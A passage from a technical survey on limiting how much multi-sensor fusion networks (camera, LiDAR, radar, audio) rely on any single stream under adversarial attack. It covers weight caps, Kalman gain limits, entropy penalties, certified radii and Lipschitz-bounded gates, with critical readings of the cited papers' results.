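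Another option is to limit the raw outputs before the softmax. Only the differences between them matter, so if the largest exceeds the smallest by at most δ, the highest possible weight is

$$w_{\max} = \frac{\exp(\delta)}{\exp(\delta) + K - 1}$$

For three streams, a cap of 0.5 requires a δ of about 0.69, and a cap of 0.4 requires 0.29. A designer can enforce the chosen δ by passing each raw output through a function with a limited range, such as δ/2 times the hyperbolic tangent. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives a simpler limit for softmax attention over L items, exp(δ)/L. With only three streams, this limit is too loose to be useful. At a δ of 0.69, it gives 0.67, while the exact maximum is 0.5. Dividing the raw outputs by a constant, a common way to even out softmax weights, doesn't limit them, since an attacker may still be able to make the raw outputs larger.

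| Method, applied to weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | Resulting weights | Highest weight possible on any input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clip at 0.5, then rescale | 0.714, 0.143, 0.143 | almost 1 |
| Project with a cap of 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mix with a floor of 0.1 | 0.66, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.8 |
| Limit the spread of raw outputs to 0.69 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the raw outputs are 1.04, −1.04 and −1.04 and that the designer clips them symmetrically around zero. Raw outputs of 2.08, 0 and 0 produce the same weights before clipping, but the same clipping changes those weights to 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29, which also respect the cap.

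A sigmoid gate needs a different calculation because its weights do not sum to one. The designer can rescale each sigmoid to run from a lower limit l to an upper limit h. In the worst case, the attacked camera has weight h, the LiDAR and radar both have weight l, and the fused score is −h + 1.5l. The score stays positive only if l is more than two thirds of h, so a cap on a sigmoid gate is of little use without a floor. With weights between 0.3 and 0.4, the worst score is +0.05, but with weights between 0 and 0.4 it is −0.4.

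### Noise limits in Kalman filters

Many robots and vehicles fuse their sensors with a Kalman filter. It predicts the next state, such as the vehicle's position, from a model of its motion. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between the measured and the predicted value. For a single quantity that fraction, called the gain, is

$$G = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where P is the variance of the error in the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement noise. The gain is the fusion weight of the measurement, and the prediction gets the rest.

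In some recent filters, a neural network estimates R from the data, so the network acts as the gate. An attacker who can push this estimate close to zero can push the sensor's gain close to one. A lower limit on R therefore caps the sensor's weight. If P is 1 and R can never fall below 1.5, the gain cannot exceed 0.4. Similarly, an upper limit on R sets a minimum weight.

The filter in *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) has limits of this kind. One network multiplies the baseline measurement noise and process noise (the uncertainty in the motion model) by factors that stay within fixed bounds. Limiting both is sensible because process noise raises P, and even with R at 1.5, a P of 6 would give a gain of 0.8. A second network then adds a bounded correction to the gain itself, so any cap computed from P and R must also allow for the largest possible correction.

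These limits are meant to keep the filter mathematically valid and stable. The experiments test inaccurate motion models and unknown noise, not attacks, but they suggest that bounded adaptation can be worthwhile. On three simulated systems, the filter reduced error by 26% to 50% compared with a standard unscented Kalman filter, which is commonly used for nonlinear systems.

*A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a related design that blends a network's noise estimates with constant values. If the blend is a weighted average, it is the Kalman counterpart of mixing, and the noise estimate can't fall below the constant's weighted share, whatever the network outputs. In either filter, however, the correction still grows in proportion to the false measurement, so limiting the gain bounds the damage only if the filter also limits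 the difference between the measurement and the prediction, which the gain multiplies.

### Entropy penalties

Many fusion systems discourage extreme weights during training without forbidding them. The usual tool is the entropy of the weights,

$$H(w) = -\sum_k w_k \ln w_k$$

which is zero when one stream has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all weights are equal. Training minimizes the task loss minus λH(w), where the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training the penalty is gone. The softmax can still output a weight of 0.99, and nothing in the network prevents an attacked input from producing it.

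The penalty is also often tiny. Moving from complete concentration to equal weights lowers the penalty by at most λ ln K, so training will favour concentration if it improves the task loss by more than that. *SpatialMind* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a λ of 0.005 in a gate that weighs three levels of geometric features, so the maximum reduction is about 0.0055. *Multi-modal Adaptive Mixture of Experts for Cold-start Recommendation* (2025) penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the weights for image and text and an equal split. Measured from the weights to the equal split, that divergence is ln K minus the entropy, so the two penalties are equivalent.

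Chlon, Chlon and Awada (2025), in *AECF*, tested an entropy penalty on a gate that combines a photograph with its captions to predict which objects the photograph shows. During training they also blanked inputs at random, at a rate that rose gradually to 40%. The table gives the mean precision of the highest-scoring label when different shares of the inputs were missing at test time:

| Training | Nothing missing | 30% missing | 50% missing |
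| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy penalty and blanking | 0.628 | 0.535 | 0.440 |
| Without the entropy penalty | 0.611 | 0.531 | 0.443 |
| Without the blanking schedule | 0.607 | 0.444 | 0.340 |

The penalty helped a little on complete inputs and made almost no difference when inputs were missing. Most of the robustness came from training with missing inputs. Without the penalty, the calibration error (the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy) was 0.010 instead of 0.009 on complete inputs, and 0.018 instead of 0.020 with half the inputs missing. Chlon and colleagues' results therefore don't support their statement that removing the penalty nearly doubles this error.

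The run without the blanking schedule is more informative about security. The gate's entropy fell to 0.12, which for two streams corresponds to weights of roughly 0.97 and 0.03. If that run kept the entropy penalty, as its label implies, the penalty did not prevent the gate from putting nearly all the weight on one stream, even without an attacker.

The same paper has a theorem that bounds the extra loss from the worst set of missing inputs by ln K/λ, plus terms that shrink during training. With two streams (K = 2) and the experiments' λ of 0.08, the first term is about 8.7. The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so the extra loss can never exceed 1 and the bound adds no information. Even a tighter bound would cover only missing inputs, not altered inputs whose content an attacker chooses.

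Zu and colleagues measured more directly what an entropy term does to the weights. *UniOMA* (Zu, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2026) trains encoders for robot sensors so that samples that are similar according to one sensor are also similar according to the others. It does this by building a consensus from all the sensors, in which each sensor has a learned weight. After 30 passes through the training data, averaged over five runs, the weights were:

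| Dataset | Sensor | With entropy term | Without entropy term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision, force and depth | Vision | 0.460 | 0.518 |
| | Force | 0.108 | 0.032 |
| | Depth | 0.432 | 0.451 |
| Vision, force and arm position | Vision | 0.634 | 0.832 |
| | Force | 0.130 | 0.057 |
| | Arm position | 0.236 | 0.111 |

The term made the weights more even, as intended, but vision still had a weight of 0.634 on the second dataset, well above the 0.42 at which the example car stops braking. Zu and colleagues list as a limitation that the term discourages concentration but doesn't prevent it.

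These weights also differ from a gate's fusion weights because each sensor has one weight for the whole dataset, and the networks that later use the encoders join the features without the weights. When Zu and colleagues swapped the images in 75% of the training samples for images from other samples, the vision weight fell from 0.46 to 0.23 in one dataset and from 0.63 to 0.38 in the other. But an attacker who alters a single camera image after training cannot change the weights, so the experiment is evidence about how an entropy term affects training, not about how a gate behaves under attack.

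### Floors on training gradients

*CAT-GS* (Tamim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a floor in addressing a different problem. When a network learns from several streams at once, the easiest stream often dominates training and the encoders for the others barely improve. *CAT-GS* counters this by scaling the gradients, the signals used to update each encoder's parameters. It estimates each stream's reliability using a separate network trained on that stream alone. When the estimates are close, it gives the weaker stream's encoder a larger share of the update and keeps both shares above a small floor.

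That floor keeps both encoders learning, but it doesn't guarantee either stream any weight in the fused output, because Tamim and colleagues scale gradients only during training and leave the forward computation unchanged. The floor also doesn't apply when one stream is clearly more reliable. The method then sets that stream's gradient share to zero so that the weaker one can catch up. The method might still help indirectly by giving the fusion network a second encoder worth relying on, but the final network can depend on one stream as heavily as before.

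### Testing a cap under attack

None of these works tests a hard cap on each stream against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the cap. The translation experiments measured translation quality, the Kalman filters were designed for unknown noise, and the tests of AECF removed inputs at random. For now, the argument for caps is based on arithmetic, though such a test may exist elsewhere.

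The closest experiment is the equal-weight baseline of Yang and colleagues, whose performance collapsed under PGD attack. With three streams, equal weights are the same as capping each weight at one third, the strictest cap possible, so capping the weights without clipping the scores has already failed in one test.

When a system caps fusion weights and clips scores, a gradient-based attack such as PGD can stall and make the defence look stronger than it is. Malaviya and colleagues derived the gradient of the projection that caps the weights, which is zero for any stream whose weight is exactly zero or at its upper limit. If the attacked stream starts with a weight of zero, PGD gets no gradient through that stream's score, which is multiplied by the weight, or through its raw gate output. Unless the altered reading also changes the other streams' raw outputs, the attack can't start, even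 if a larger change would have broken the defence. Clipping also makes the gradient zero for scores beyond the limits. An adaptive attack could get around both problems by using an ordinary softmax and unclipped scores to choose its steps, measuring success on the real network, and starting from many different altered inputs.

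## Fixed reliance set by how fragile each stream is

A cap of 0.42 on every sensor treats all sensors alike, as does equal weighting. But a camera and a LiDAR carry different information, and a small change in the reading may shift one sensor's score much more than the other's. A designer who knows these differences can fix how strongly the output depends on each stream, with the same setting for all inputs. In simple models, equal dependence is usually the wrong target.

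### Dividing up what both sensors know

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, start from a linear model with two sources. The quantity to predict is

$$y = \beta_1 \cdot z_1 + \beta_2 \cdot z_2 + \beta_3 \cdot z_3$$

Only source 1 contains z₁, only source 2 contains z₂, and both contain z₃. For a camera and a LiDAR, z₁ might be colour, z₂ distance, and z₃ the signs of an object that show up in both readings. A fusion model has to get each private part from the one source that has it, but it can divide the shared part between the sources in any proportion:

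$$f = \underbrace{\beta_1 \cdot z_1 + g_1 \cdot z_3}_{\text{from source 1}} \; + \; \underbrace{\beta_2 \cdot z_2 + g_2 \cdot z_3}_{\text{from source 2}}, \qquad g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$$

Every such split gives exactly the right answer on clean data, so safe and dangerous splits have the same clean accuracy. Suppose each part is a single number, each private coefficient is 1, and the shared coefficient is 10. If the model splits the shared coefficient into 0.1 for source 1 and 9.9 for source 2, an error of 1 in both parts of source 1 shifts the output by 1.1, while the same error in source 2 shifts it by 10.9. With an even split, either error shifts the output by 6.

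The standard least-squares solution happens to give the even split, and so does training with noise on both sources at once. But if the private parts differ in size, the even split is not the best protection against a fault in one source. Kim and Ghosh therefore minimize the loss under the worst single fault, which they call MAXSSN (maximum single source noise):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAXSSN}} = \max_i \; \mathcal{L}\big(y,\, f(x_i + \varepsilon_i,\, x_{-i})\big)$$

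Let the noise be independent in every element, with mean zero and variance σ². If only source 1 is noisy, the expected squared error is σ²(‖β₁‖² + ‖g₁‖²), and for source 2 it is σ²(‖β₂‖² + ‖g₂‖²). Giving source 1 more of the shared part raises the first error and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. With g₁ = θβ₃ and g₂ = (1 − θ)β₃, this happens at

$$\theta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\beta_2\|^2 - \|\beta_1\|^2}{\|\beta_3\|^2}\right)$$

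If the formula gives a value above 1, source 1 should supply the whole shared part, and if it gives a value below 0, source 2 should. The table takes squared lengths of 1, 4 and 9 for β₁, β₂ and β₃, with errors in units of σ²:

| Source 1's share of the shared part | Error if source 1 is noisy | Error if source 2 is noisy | Worse of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 1/2 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
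| 2/3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Source 2 has more unique information, so it should supply less of the information it shares with source 1. The best split equalizes the damage each source can do.

Unequal noise moves the target further from an even split. If both private parts have a squared length of 1, the shared part stays at 9, and the standard deviation of the noise in source 2 is doubled, an even split has a worst error of 13. Taking about 76% of the shared part from source 1 reduces this error to 6.1.

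Kim and Ghosh also analyse attacks on a linear classifier, but only in theory. If the attacker can change each element by up to ε, an attack on source 1 lowers the correct class's lead by ε(‖β₁‖₁ + ‖g₁‖₁), where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. They conclude that when the private parts are fairly balanced, adversarial training on all sources at once protects just as well against an attack on one source. However, this training may not find the best way to split the shared part between the sources. Suppose the absolute weights sum to 1 for source 1's private part, 2 for source 2's and 3 for the shared part. An attack on both sources then lowers the lead by 6ε for every sensible split, so training against it doesn't favour any of them. An attack on a single source can lower the lead by at most 3ε under the best split, but by up to 4ε if the classifier takes the whole shared part from source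 1.

### Training a detector for its worst single sensor

In a deep network, nobody knows which parameters handle the shared information, so Kim and Ghosh train the whole network, alternating between clean and noisy steps. In a noisy step, their algorithm TrainSSN adds noise to each sensor in turn, computes the loss each time and updates the network using only the largest loss. TrainSSNAlt needs less computation because it adds noise to only one sensor per noisy step, in rotation, and does not compare losses.

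They also propose a different fusion layer, the latent ensemble layer. Their test network, the object detector AVOD, averages camera and LiDAR features channel by channel, where a channel is one map of features. The fifth camera channel, for example, always mixes with the fifth LiDAR channel, even if they represent unrelated things. The latent ensemble layer instead learns a weighted mix of all channels from both sensors for each output channel, and a penalty pushes many of the weights towards zero. After training, the weights are the same for every input.

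The tests used car detection on KITTI with strong random noise. Its standard deviation was three quarters of the brightness range for camera pixels and 0.15 for LiDAR coordinates. The table gives the average precision of 3D detection for cars of moderate difficulty:

| Fusion layer | Training | Clean | Worse result with one noisy sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Clean data only | 72.7 | 41.8 |
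| Average | Noise on both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Average | TrainSSN | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| Average | TrainSSNAlt | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Average | TrainSSNAlt with frozen encoders | 72.0 | 56.2 |
| Latent ensemble | Clean data only | 67.7 | 54.0 |
| Latent ensemble | TrainSSN | 65.0 | 60.4 |

TrainSSN raised the worse result by 20 points and narrowed the gap between the two sensors from 22.4 points to 3.4. On clean data, precision barely changed for easy cars, from 76.4 to 76.3, but fell by 5.6 points for moderate cars, although Kim and Ghosh describe clean performance as preserved. The latent ensemble layer caused a similar drop even without noise in training.

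The run with frozen encoders is the closest to the linear model, because only the fusion layers and later layers could change. It lost less than a point on clean data and gained 14 points under noise, arguably the best trade-off in the table. TrainSSN with frozen encoders reached only 53.9 under noise, compared with 62.1 when the whole network could change. Much of TrainSSN's gain therefore seems to come from encoders that tolerate noise, and less from a better division of reliance across streams.

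In a second test, Kim and Ghosh removed three of every four LiDAR lasers or image rows. With the latent ensemble layer, TrainSSN scored 57.9 in the worse case, compared with 51.7 for training on clean data. Both tests simulate benign failures. The paper leaves attacks on deep fusion models to future work. Yang, Lin and colleagues later attacked the latent ensemble layer as one of their baselines.

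### Reliance and fragility multiply

In the linear model, the danger from a source depends on its coefficients and its noise. In a deep network, it also depends on how much the encoder amplifies a small change in the reading. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, combine the two in one formula. (They are a different group from Yang, Lin and colleagues.) Their network has an encoder for each of two streams and a single linear layer that turns the joined features into class scores, without a gate. The correct class leads a rival class by

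$$D = c_1 \zeta_1 + c_2 \zeta_2 + b$$

The unimodal margin ζ_m is the distance from stream m's features to the boundary between the two classes in that stream's own part of the classifier. The integration factor c_m (not a cap here) is how much the lead changes per unit of that margin, and b is a constant. The Lipschitz constant τ_m is the most the margin can change per unit of change in the raw input.

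An attack of size r on stream 1 lowers ζ₁ by at most τ₁r and the lead by at most c₁τ₁r. The rival cannot win until the lead is gone, so every attack smaller than

$$r_1 = \frac{D}{c_1 \tau_1}$$

fails. This is the certified radius for an attack on stream 1. If the attacker can alter both streams, the denominator becomes √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²). A guarantee for the whole classification needs the smallest radius over all rival classes. Yang, Wei and colleagues call the product c_mτ_m the vulnerability indicator. Since the lead D is the same whichever stream is attacked, the stream with the larger indicator has the smaller certified radius.

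Suppose that a camera and a LiDAR both have a margin of 1 and b is zero, but the camera's τ is 4 and the LiDAR's is 1:

| Camera factor | LiDAR factor | Lead | Radius, camera attacked | Radius, LiDAR attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Shifting reliance to the LiDAR raises the smaller radius from 0.5 to 1.25 without changing the lead. If both margins are positive and b is zero, equal indicators always give the best worst case, because whenever one indicator is smaller, the designer can raise that stream's factor and increase the lead without increasing the larger indicator. This argument fails for any input where one stream points to the wrong class, and a fixed factor cannot adapt to that input.

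A common cap on the weights ignores τ. In this example, the camera's factor can be only a quarter of the LiDAR's if equally large attacks on either are to do equal damage. A common cap strict enough for the camera would waste much of what the LiDAR offers, and a looser one would let attacks on the camera do too much damage. A common cap makes sense in the special case of the braking car, because its attacker can move any sensor's score across the same range, from −1 to 1. Against an attacker with a limited budget, each stream's cap should be inversely proportional to the product of its τ and the attacker's budget for that stream. The budget matters because a change of 1 in pixel brightness is not comparable to a change of 1 in a sound spectrogram.

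### Training for a larger certified radius

Ordinary training can make the indicators very unequal. Networks tend to rely most on the stream that is easiest to learn from, which gives that stream a large integration factor and leaves the others with small margins. That stream may also be the fragile one. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of ten-second video clips showing 31 kinds of human action, the network relied most on sound, which was much easier to attack.

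Adjusting the factors directly is difficult because the same classifier weights determine both c and ζ. Yang, Wei and colleagues separate them in a procedure called Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT). Within each stream, the classifier's weight vectors for the different classes must have length one and be at right angles to each other. A separate number a then sets how much each stream counts towards each class:

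$$s_k = a_k^{(1)} v_k^{(1)} \cdot \phi_1(x_1) + a_k^{(2)} v_k^{(2)} \cdot \phi_2(x_2) + b_k$$

Here s_k is the score for class k, φ_m is the encoder of stream m, and v_k is the weight vector. The distance between any two of a stream's weight vectors is now always √2, so the classifier cannot rely more on a stream by lengthening its weight vectors.

Training then has two steps. The first trains the whole network with the usual classification loss plus a term that raises the smallest unimodal margins, which mainly helps the neglected stream. The second freezes the encoders and weight vectors and changes only the numbers a to increase the average certified radius. The resulting weights differ between classes but not between inputs.

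The table shows accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds in percent. PGD attacked one stream at a time, with a budget of 1.0 on the overall (Euclidean) size of the change:

| Training | Clean | Video attacked | Sound attacked | Video missing | Sound missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 68.2 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
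| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 |

CRMT tripled accuracy under attacks on sound and also improved clean accuracy, so rebalancing need not reduce accuracy when all the sensors work. But sound remained the more fragile stream in every row, and under attacks on sound, CRMT alone did worse than adversarial training. Combining the two did best, presumably because adversarial training makes the encoder less fragile while CRMT reduces reliance on it. Some of the difference between the streams may be an artefact of using the same numerical attack budget for images and spectrograms.

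The gains also varied between datasets. On UCF101, a set of action videos whose two streams are colour images and motion, CRMT scored 43.3% when PGD attacked both streams, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training and 59.8% for adversarial training. In a separate comparison, Yang, Wei and colleagues found that step 2 alone brought the indicators only slightly closer together. Changing the weights therefore seems to help little if one stream has never learned to distinguish the classes.

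The term "certifiable" applies more to the formula than to the tests, because the main results are only accuracies under particular attacks. A guarantee for a trained network needs a proven upper limit on τ, a constant the paper describes as computationally demanding to determine.

The basic formula also requires the streams to stay separate up to the final layer. In a transformer, where the streams affect each other's features before that layer, Yang, Wei and colleagues used only step 1 because the assumptions behind step 2 no longer held. Accuracy under PGD rose from 22.8% to 23.7% for attacks on sound and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% for attacks on video. In an appendix, they extend the formula with a constant for the effect of each input on each stream's margin. A gate would also need such a constant, since an attack on the camera can change the LiDAR's weight.

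### Flattening the suspect stream's scores

CRMT changes the training, but a designer may have only finished networks to combine. *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a correction after training. The method first multiplies the class probabilities from two separately trained classifiers, divides by how common each class is, and rescales the results to sum to one. This rule is correct if the two inputs are independent once the class is known. A camera and a microphone often violate that assumption, for instance when distance makes an object both look small and sound quiet. In terms of logits, the rule adds the two classifiers' outputs and a constant for each class.

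The correction multiplies the suspect stream's logits by a matrix M, which Gao and colleagues choose by minimizing

$$(1-\gamma)\,\|J M W\|_F^2 + \gamma\,\|M - I\|_F^2$$

J describes how the fused probabilities respond to the logits, and W is the last layer of the suspect network. Their product with M is a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which the fused probabilities change with that network's features. The first term makes these rates small. The second keeps M close to the identity matrix I, which would leave the prediction unchanged, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. Because J depends on M, Gao and colleagues compute J from the uncorrected prediction, which leaves a linear equation for M with a unique solution.

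For a single two-class network, they prove that the correction never changes the predicted class. It can change the class in fusion because it flattens the suspect stream's logits while the other stream's stay at full strength, so the other stream's logits determine the prediction in more cases.

The choice of γ applies to all inputs, but the system computes a new M for each one, so the actual reliance is not fixed. The minimized rates treat M as constant, while an attack changes it, much as an attack can change a gate's weights. Gao and colleagues also derive a bound on the change in the fused probabilities, under a further assumption:

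$$\|p' - p\| \;\le\; l\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma K}{2(1-\gamma)}}\;\|\varepsilon\|$$

where l is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, K the number of classes and ε the change in the input. Two lists of probabilities can never be more than √2 apart. With ten classes and a γ of 0.5, the bound is therefore informative only if l‖ε‖ is below about 0.63.

The table compares the correction with replacing the attacked stream's network by one that had undergone a fast form of adversarial training. It shows accuracy in percent under PGD. AV-MNIST pairs images of digits with spoken digits, RAVDESS contains acted emotions, and the VGGSound test used 100 classes of video with sound:

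| Dataset and attacked stream | Plain fusion | With the correction | Plain fusion, adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AV-MNIST, sound | 92.7 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| AV-MNIST, image | 79.9 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| RAVDESS, sound | 63.3 | 68.1 | 90.7 |
| VGGSound, video | 26.0 | 28.5 | 57.7 |

The correction added 1 to 5 points. On three of the four tests, adversarial training helped far more. The VGGSound result is especially poor. The untouched sound network alone was right 54.4% of the time, so ignoring the video would have been much better than correcting it. When images were the suspect stream on AV-MNIST, the correction also lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 91.3%. These tests correct only the attacked stream, which assumes the designer knows which stream that is. Gao and colleagues also ran a variant that corrects both streams.

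### Certificates for the fused output

Other methods guarantee the output of the whole system without calculating what each stream contributes. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *MMCert*, do this by voting. They take many random subsets of the input, each with k_i of the n_i elements from stream i, such as pixels or frames. The network classifies every subset, and the most frequent answer wins. If an attacker has changed r_i elements in each stream, the chance that a random subset contains none of them is

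$$P = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

At worst, every subset with a changed element switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up. The winner is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if its lead in the share of votes is more than 2(1 − P), apart from small rounding terms.

For emotion recognition on RAVDESS, each subset had 5 of 108 image frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If the attacker can change eight frames in each stream, P is about 0.61 and the required lead is 0.78. In this case, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of test samples, while an older method that draws from both streams as one pool guaranteed none. With ten changed frames in each stream, the required lead is 0.93. The experiments used only 100 subsets per sample, too few to establish such a lead at the chosen confidence level, so guaranteed accuracy fell to zero.

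The numbers k_i resemble a fixed reliance because they determine how much of each stream the network can use. In a test of road detection from colour and depth images, Wang and colleagues kept a total of 10,000 pixels and varied the ratio of colour to depth. Keeping nine colour pixels for every depth pixel gave the best guarantees when the attacker could change more depth pixels than colour pixels, but the ratio made little difference when the attacker could change equal numbers of each. They advise sampling less from the stream that is easier to attack, provided that clean accuracy does not suffer.

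Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, address a different threat, in which the car ahead turns or moves and so changes the camera image and the LiDAR points together. Their system adds random noise to both readings many times, with a separate noise level for each sensor, and reports the median detection confidence. To cover a whole range of angles or distances, they test a grid of values and lower the guaranteed confidence to allow for the gaps. Let M_x and M_p be the largest distances between an untested image or point cloud and the nearest tested one, and σ_x and σ_p the noise levels. The guarantee then replaces the median by the percentile

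$$\Phi(-d), \qquad d = \sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both distances are half the noise level, this is the 24th percentile. The system takes it at every grid point and guarantees the lowest of these confidences.

In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues' best result was certified detection in 100% of the rotation tests. The certified overlap between the predicted and true boxes reached 53.23%. The paper reports the largest gain over single-sensor models as 48.39% in the abstract but 53.23% in the introduction.

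Neither certificate limits how much the output depends on any one stream. A network that ignored the LiDAR could still get an MMCert guarantee against a few changed pixels, because most random subsets would leave those pixels out. If an attacker took over the whole camera, P would be zero and the guarantee would no longer apply, although the LiDAR might still show the obstacle clearly.

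## Gates whose weights can change only slowly

Unlike a capped gate, a Lipschitz gate can give one sensor nearly all the weight, but its weights can change only slowly as the readings change. If w(x) is the list of fusion weights for the readings x, the gate's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

$$\|w(x') - w(x)\| \;\le\; L\,\|x' - x\|$$

holds for every pair of readings. Lengths in this section are Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squares) unless the text says otherwise. Nightfall changes almost every pixel of a camera image by a large amount, so the gate can still move most of the weight to the LiDAR. A slight alteration can move only a little.

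The definition does not limit how large a weight can be. A gate that gives the radar a weight of 0.99 on every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero because its weights never change, but an attacker who takes over the radar can still control the car.

### Multiplying the constants along the gate

When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their two constants. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists this rule and the constants of common network parts. For a softmax gate, three kinds of factor matter.

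The first factor is the encoder. A single-source adversary alters only stream k, so only the constant E_k of that stream's encoder counts. Next come the gate's own layers. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W can lengthen a change by at most the spectral norm of W, which is the matrix's largest singular value. Between layers, many networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its constant is 1, so it drops out of the product. The last factor is the softmax, with a constant of 1/2. If the designer divides the raw outputs by a temperature T before the softmax, this becomes 1/(2T). Together,

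$$L \;\le\; E_k \cdot \prod_{\ell} \|W_\ell\|_2 \cdot \frac{1}{2T}$$

Luo and colleagues point out that earlier papers gave the softmax a Lipschitz constant of 1. This is a valid upper bound, but it overstates a gate's sensitivity by a factor of two.

An attacker's gain depends on how much weight moves between streams. For K streams, this amount is at most √K/2 times the Euclidean length of the change in the weights. The gate's slope λ is the resulting upper limit on the weight that can move per unit of perturbation. With two streams, a temperature of 1, and a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the encoder and every layer, the slope is 0.35.

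Ordinary training does not produce such constants. If an encoder has ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 each, the product is 1,024 and the slope is 362, so the bound allows a perturbation of length 0.003 to move all the weight. The true constant may be far lower, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most. If these directions were random and independent, the product for ten layers would be about 30,000 times too high, according to an estimate cited in the review. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so a designer cannot rely on this correction.

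Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a gate can be much smaller than a whole detector. The rebuilt NetGated has only 64 numbers between its two gate layers. At that size, methods that give tighter bounds but are too slow for a whole detector, such as semidefinite or integer programming, should be more practical. The encoder in front of the gate is still hard to bound. A designer could give the gate its own small encoder with a low constant and leave the main encoders unrestricted.

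### Spectral normalisation

The usual way to keep a layer's constant low is spectral normalisation, which divides the layer's matrix by its spectral norm. No change can then grow longer as it passes through the layer. Finding the norm exactly is slow for a large matrix, so training procedures estimate it by power iteration. This starts from random lists u and v of length one and repeats two steps:

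$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{W v}{\|W v\|}$$

The estimate is uᵀWv. Its error shrinks with each round roughly in proportion to the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest, so it converges slowly when the two are close. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so a matrix divided by it may still have a norm slightly above 1. A designer who wants a guarantee should compute the norm exactly after training or leave a margin.

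Normalisation fixes only the largest singular value. The others are often below 1, so most changes in the input shrink at every layer, and a deep gate may hardly react to its input. Orthogonal matrices avoid this shrinkage because their singular values are all 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to build them, including the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into the orthogonal matrix (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹.

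When every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the temperature sets the slope. For two streams and an encoder constant of 1, lowering the slope from 0.35 to 0.1 takes a temperature of about 3.5. Raising the temperature can also narrow the range of the weights. If the joined features have a length of at most one and the layers add no constant offsets, the highest possible weight is 0.80 at a temperature of 1 and 0.60 at 3.5. Adding offsets removes this restriction because they can shift the weights to any level without changing the slope.

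### Hard gates and attention

A hard gate, which gives all the weight to the stream with the highest raw output, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Where two streams tie, an arbitrarily small change in the readings can move all the weight from one to the other, so the ratio of the change in weight to the change in readings has no upper limit. The softmax gate's Lipschitz constant, 1/(2T), likewise grows without limit as T approaches zero and the softmax becomes a hard gate. A rule that disconnects a sensor when a fault score passes a threshold also has no finite Lipschitz constant.

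Ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so spectral normalisation of the attention matrices is not enough on its own to limit how fast its output can change. Attention computes its raw scores by multiplying features of one part of the input by features of another, so the slope of a score with respect to one grows with the size of the other. Researchers have derived upper limits on the constant for inputs within a fixed distance of a given point, and one of these limits grows with the square of the input's length.

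A designer can restore a finite Lipschitz constant by limiting the length of each feature vector. Scaling only the vectors longer than 1 down to length 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Dividing every vector by its length instead has a slope of one over that length, which is very large when a sensor's features are close to zero.

### Weights that move between disagreeing experts

Shifting weight between two streams changes the output only if their scores differ. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, put this into a lemma about mixtures of experts in which every expert processes the same input x. The router multiplies x by a learned vector s_i for each expert and applies a softmax, which gives the weights p_i. If expert i computes f_i(x) and has the Lipschitz constant L_i, the slope of the mixture f is at most

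$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \sum_i p_i L_i \;+\; \Big\|\sum_i p_i\, f_i(x)\,(s_i - \bar{s})\Big\|, \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_j p_j s_j$$

The proof applies the product rule, which gives one term for the direct path and one for the gate path.

For two experts with weights p and 1 − p, the second term is the length of p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₂)(s₁ − s₂). It vanishes if one expert has all the weight or if both experts agree. At equal weights it reaches

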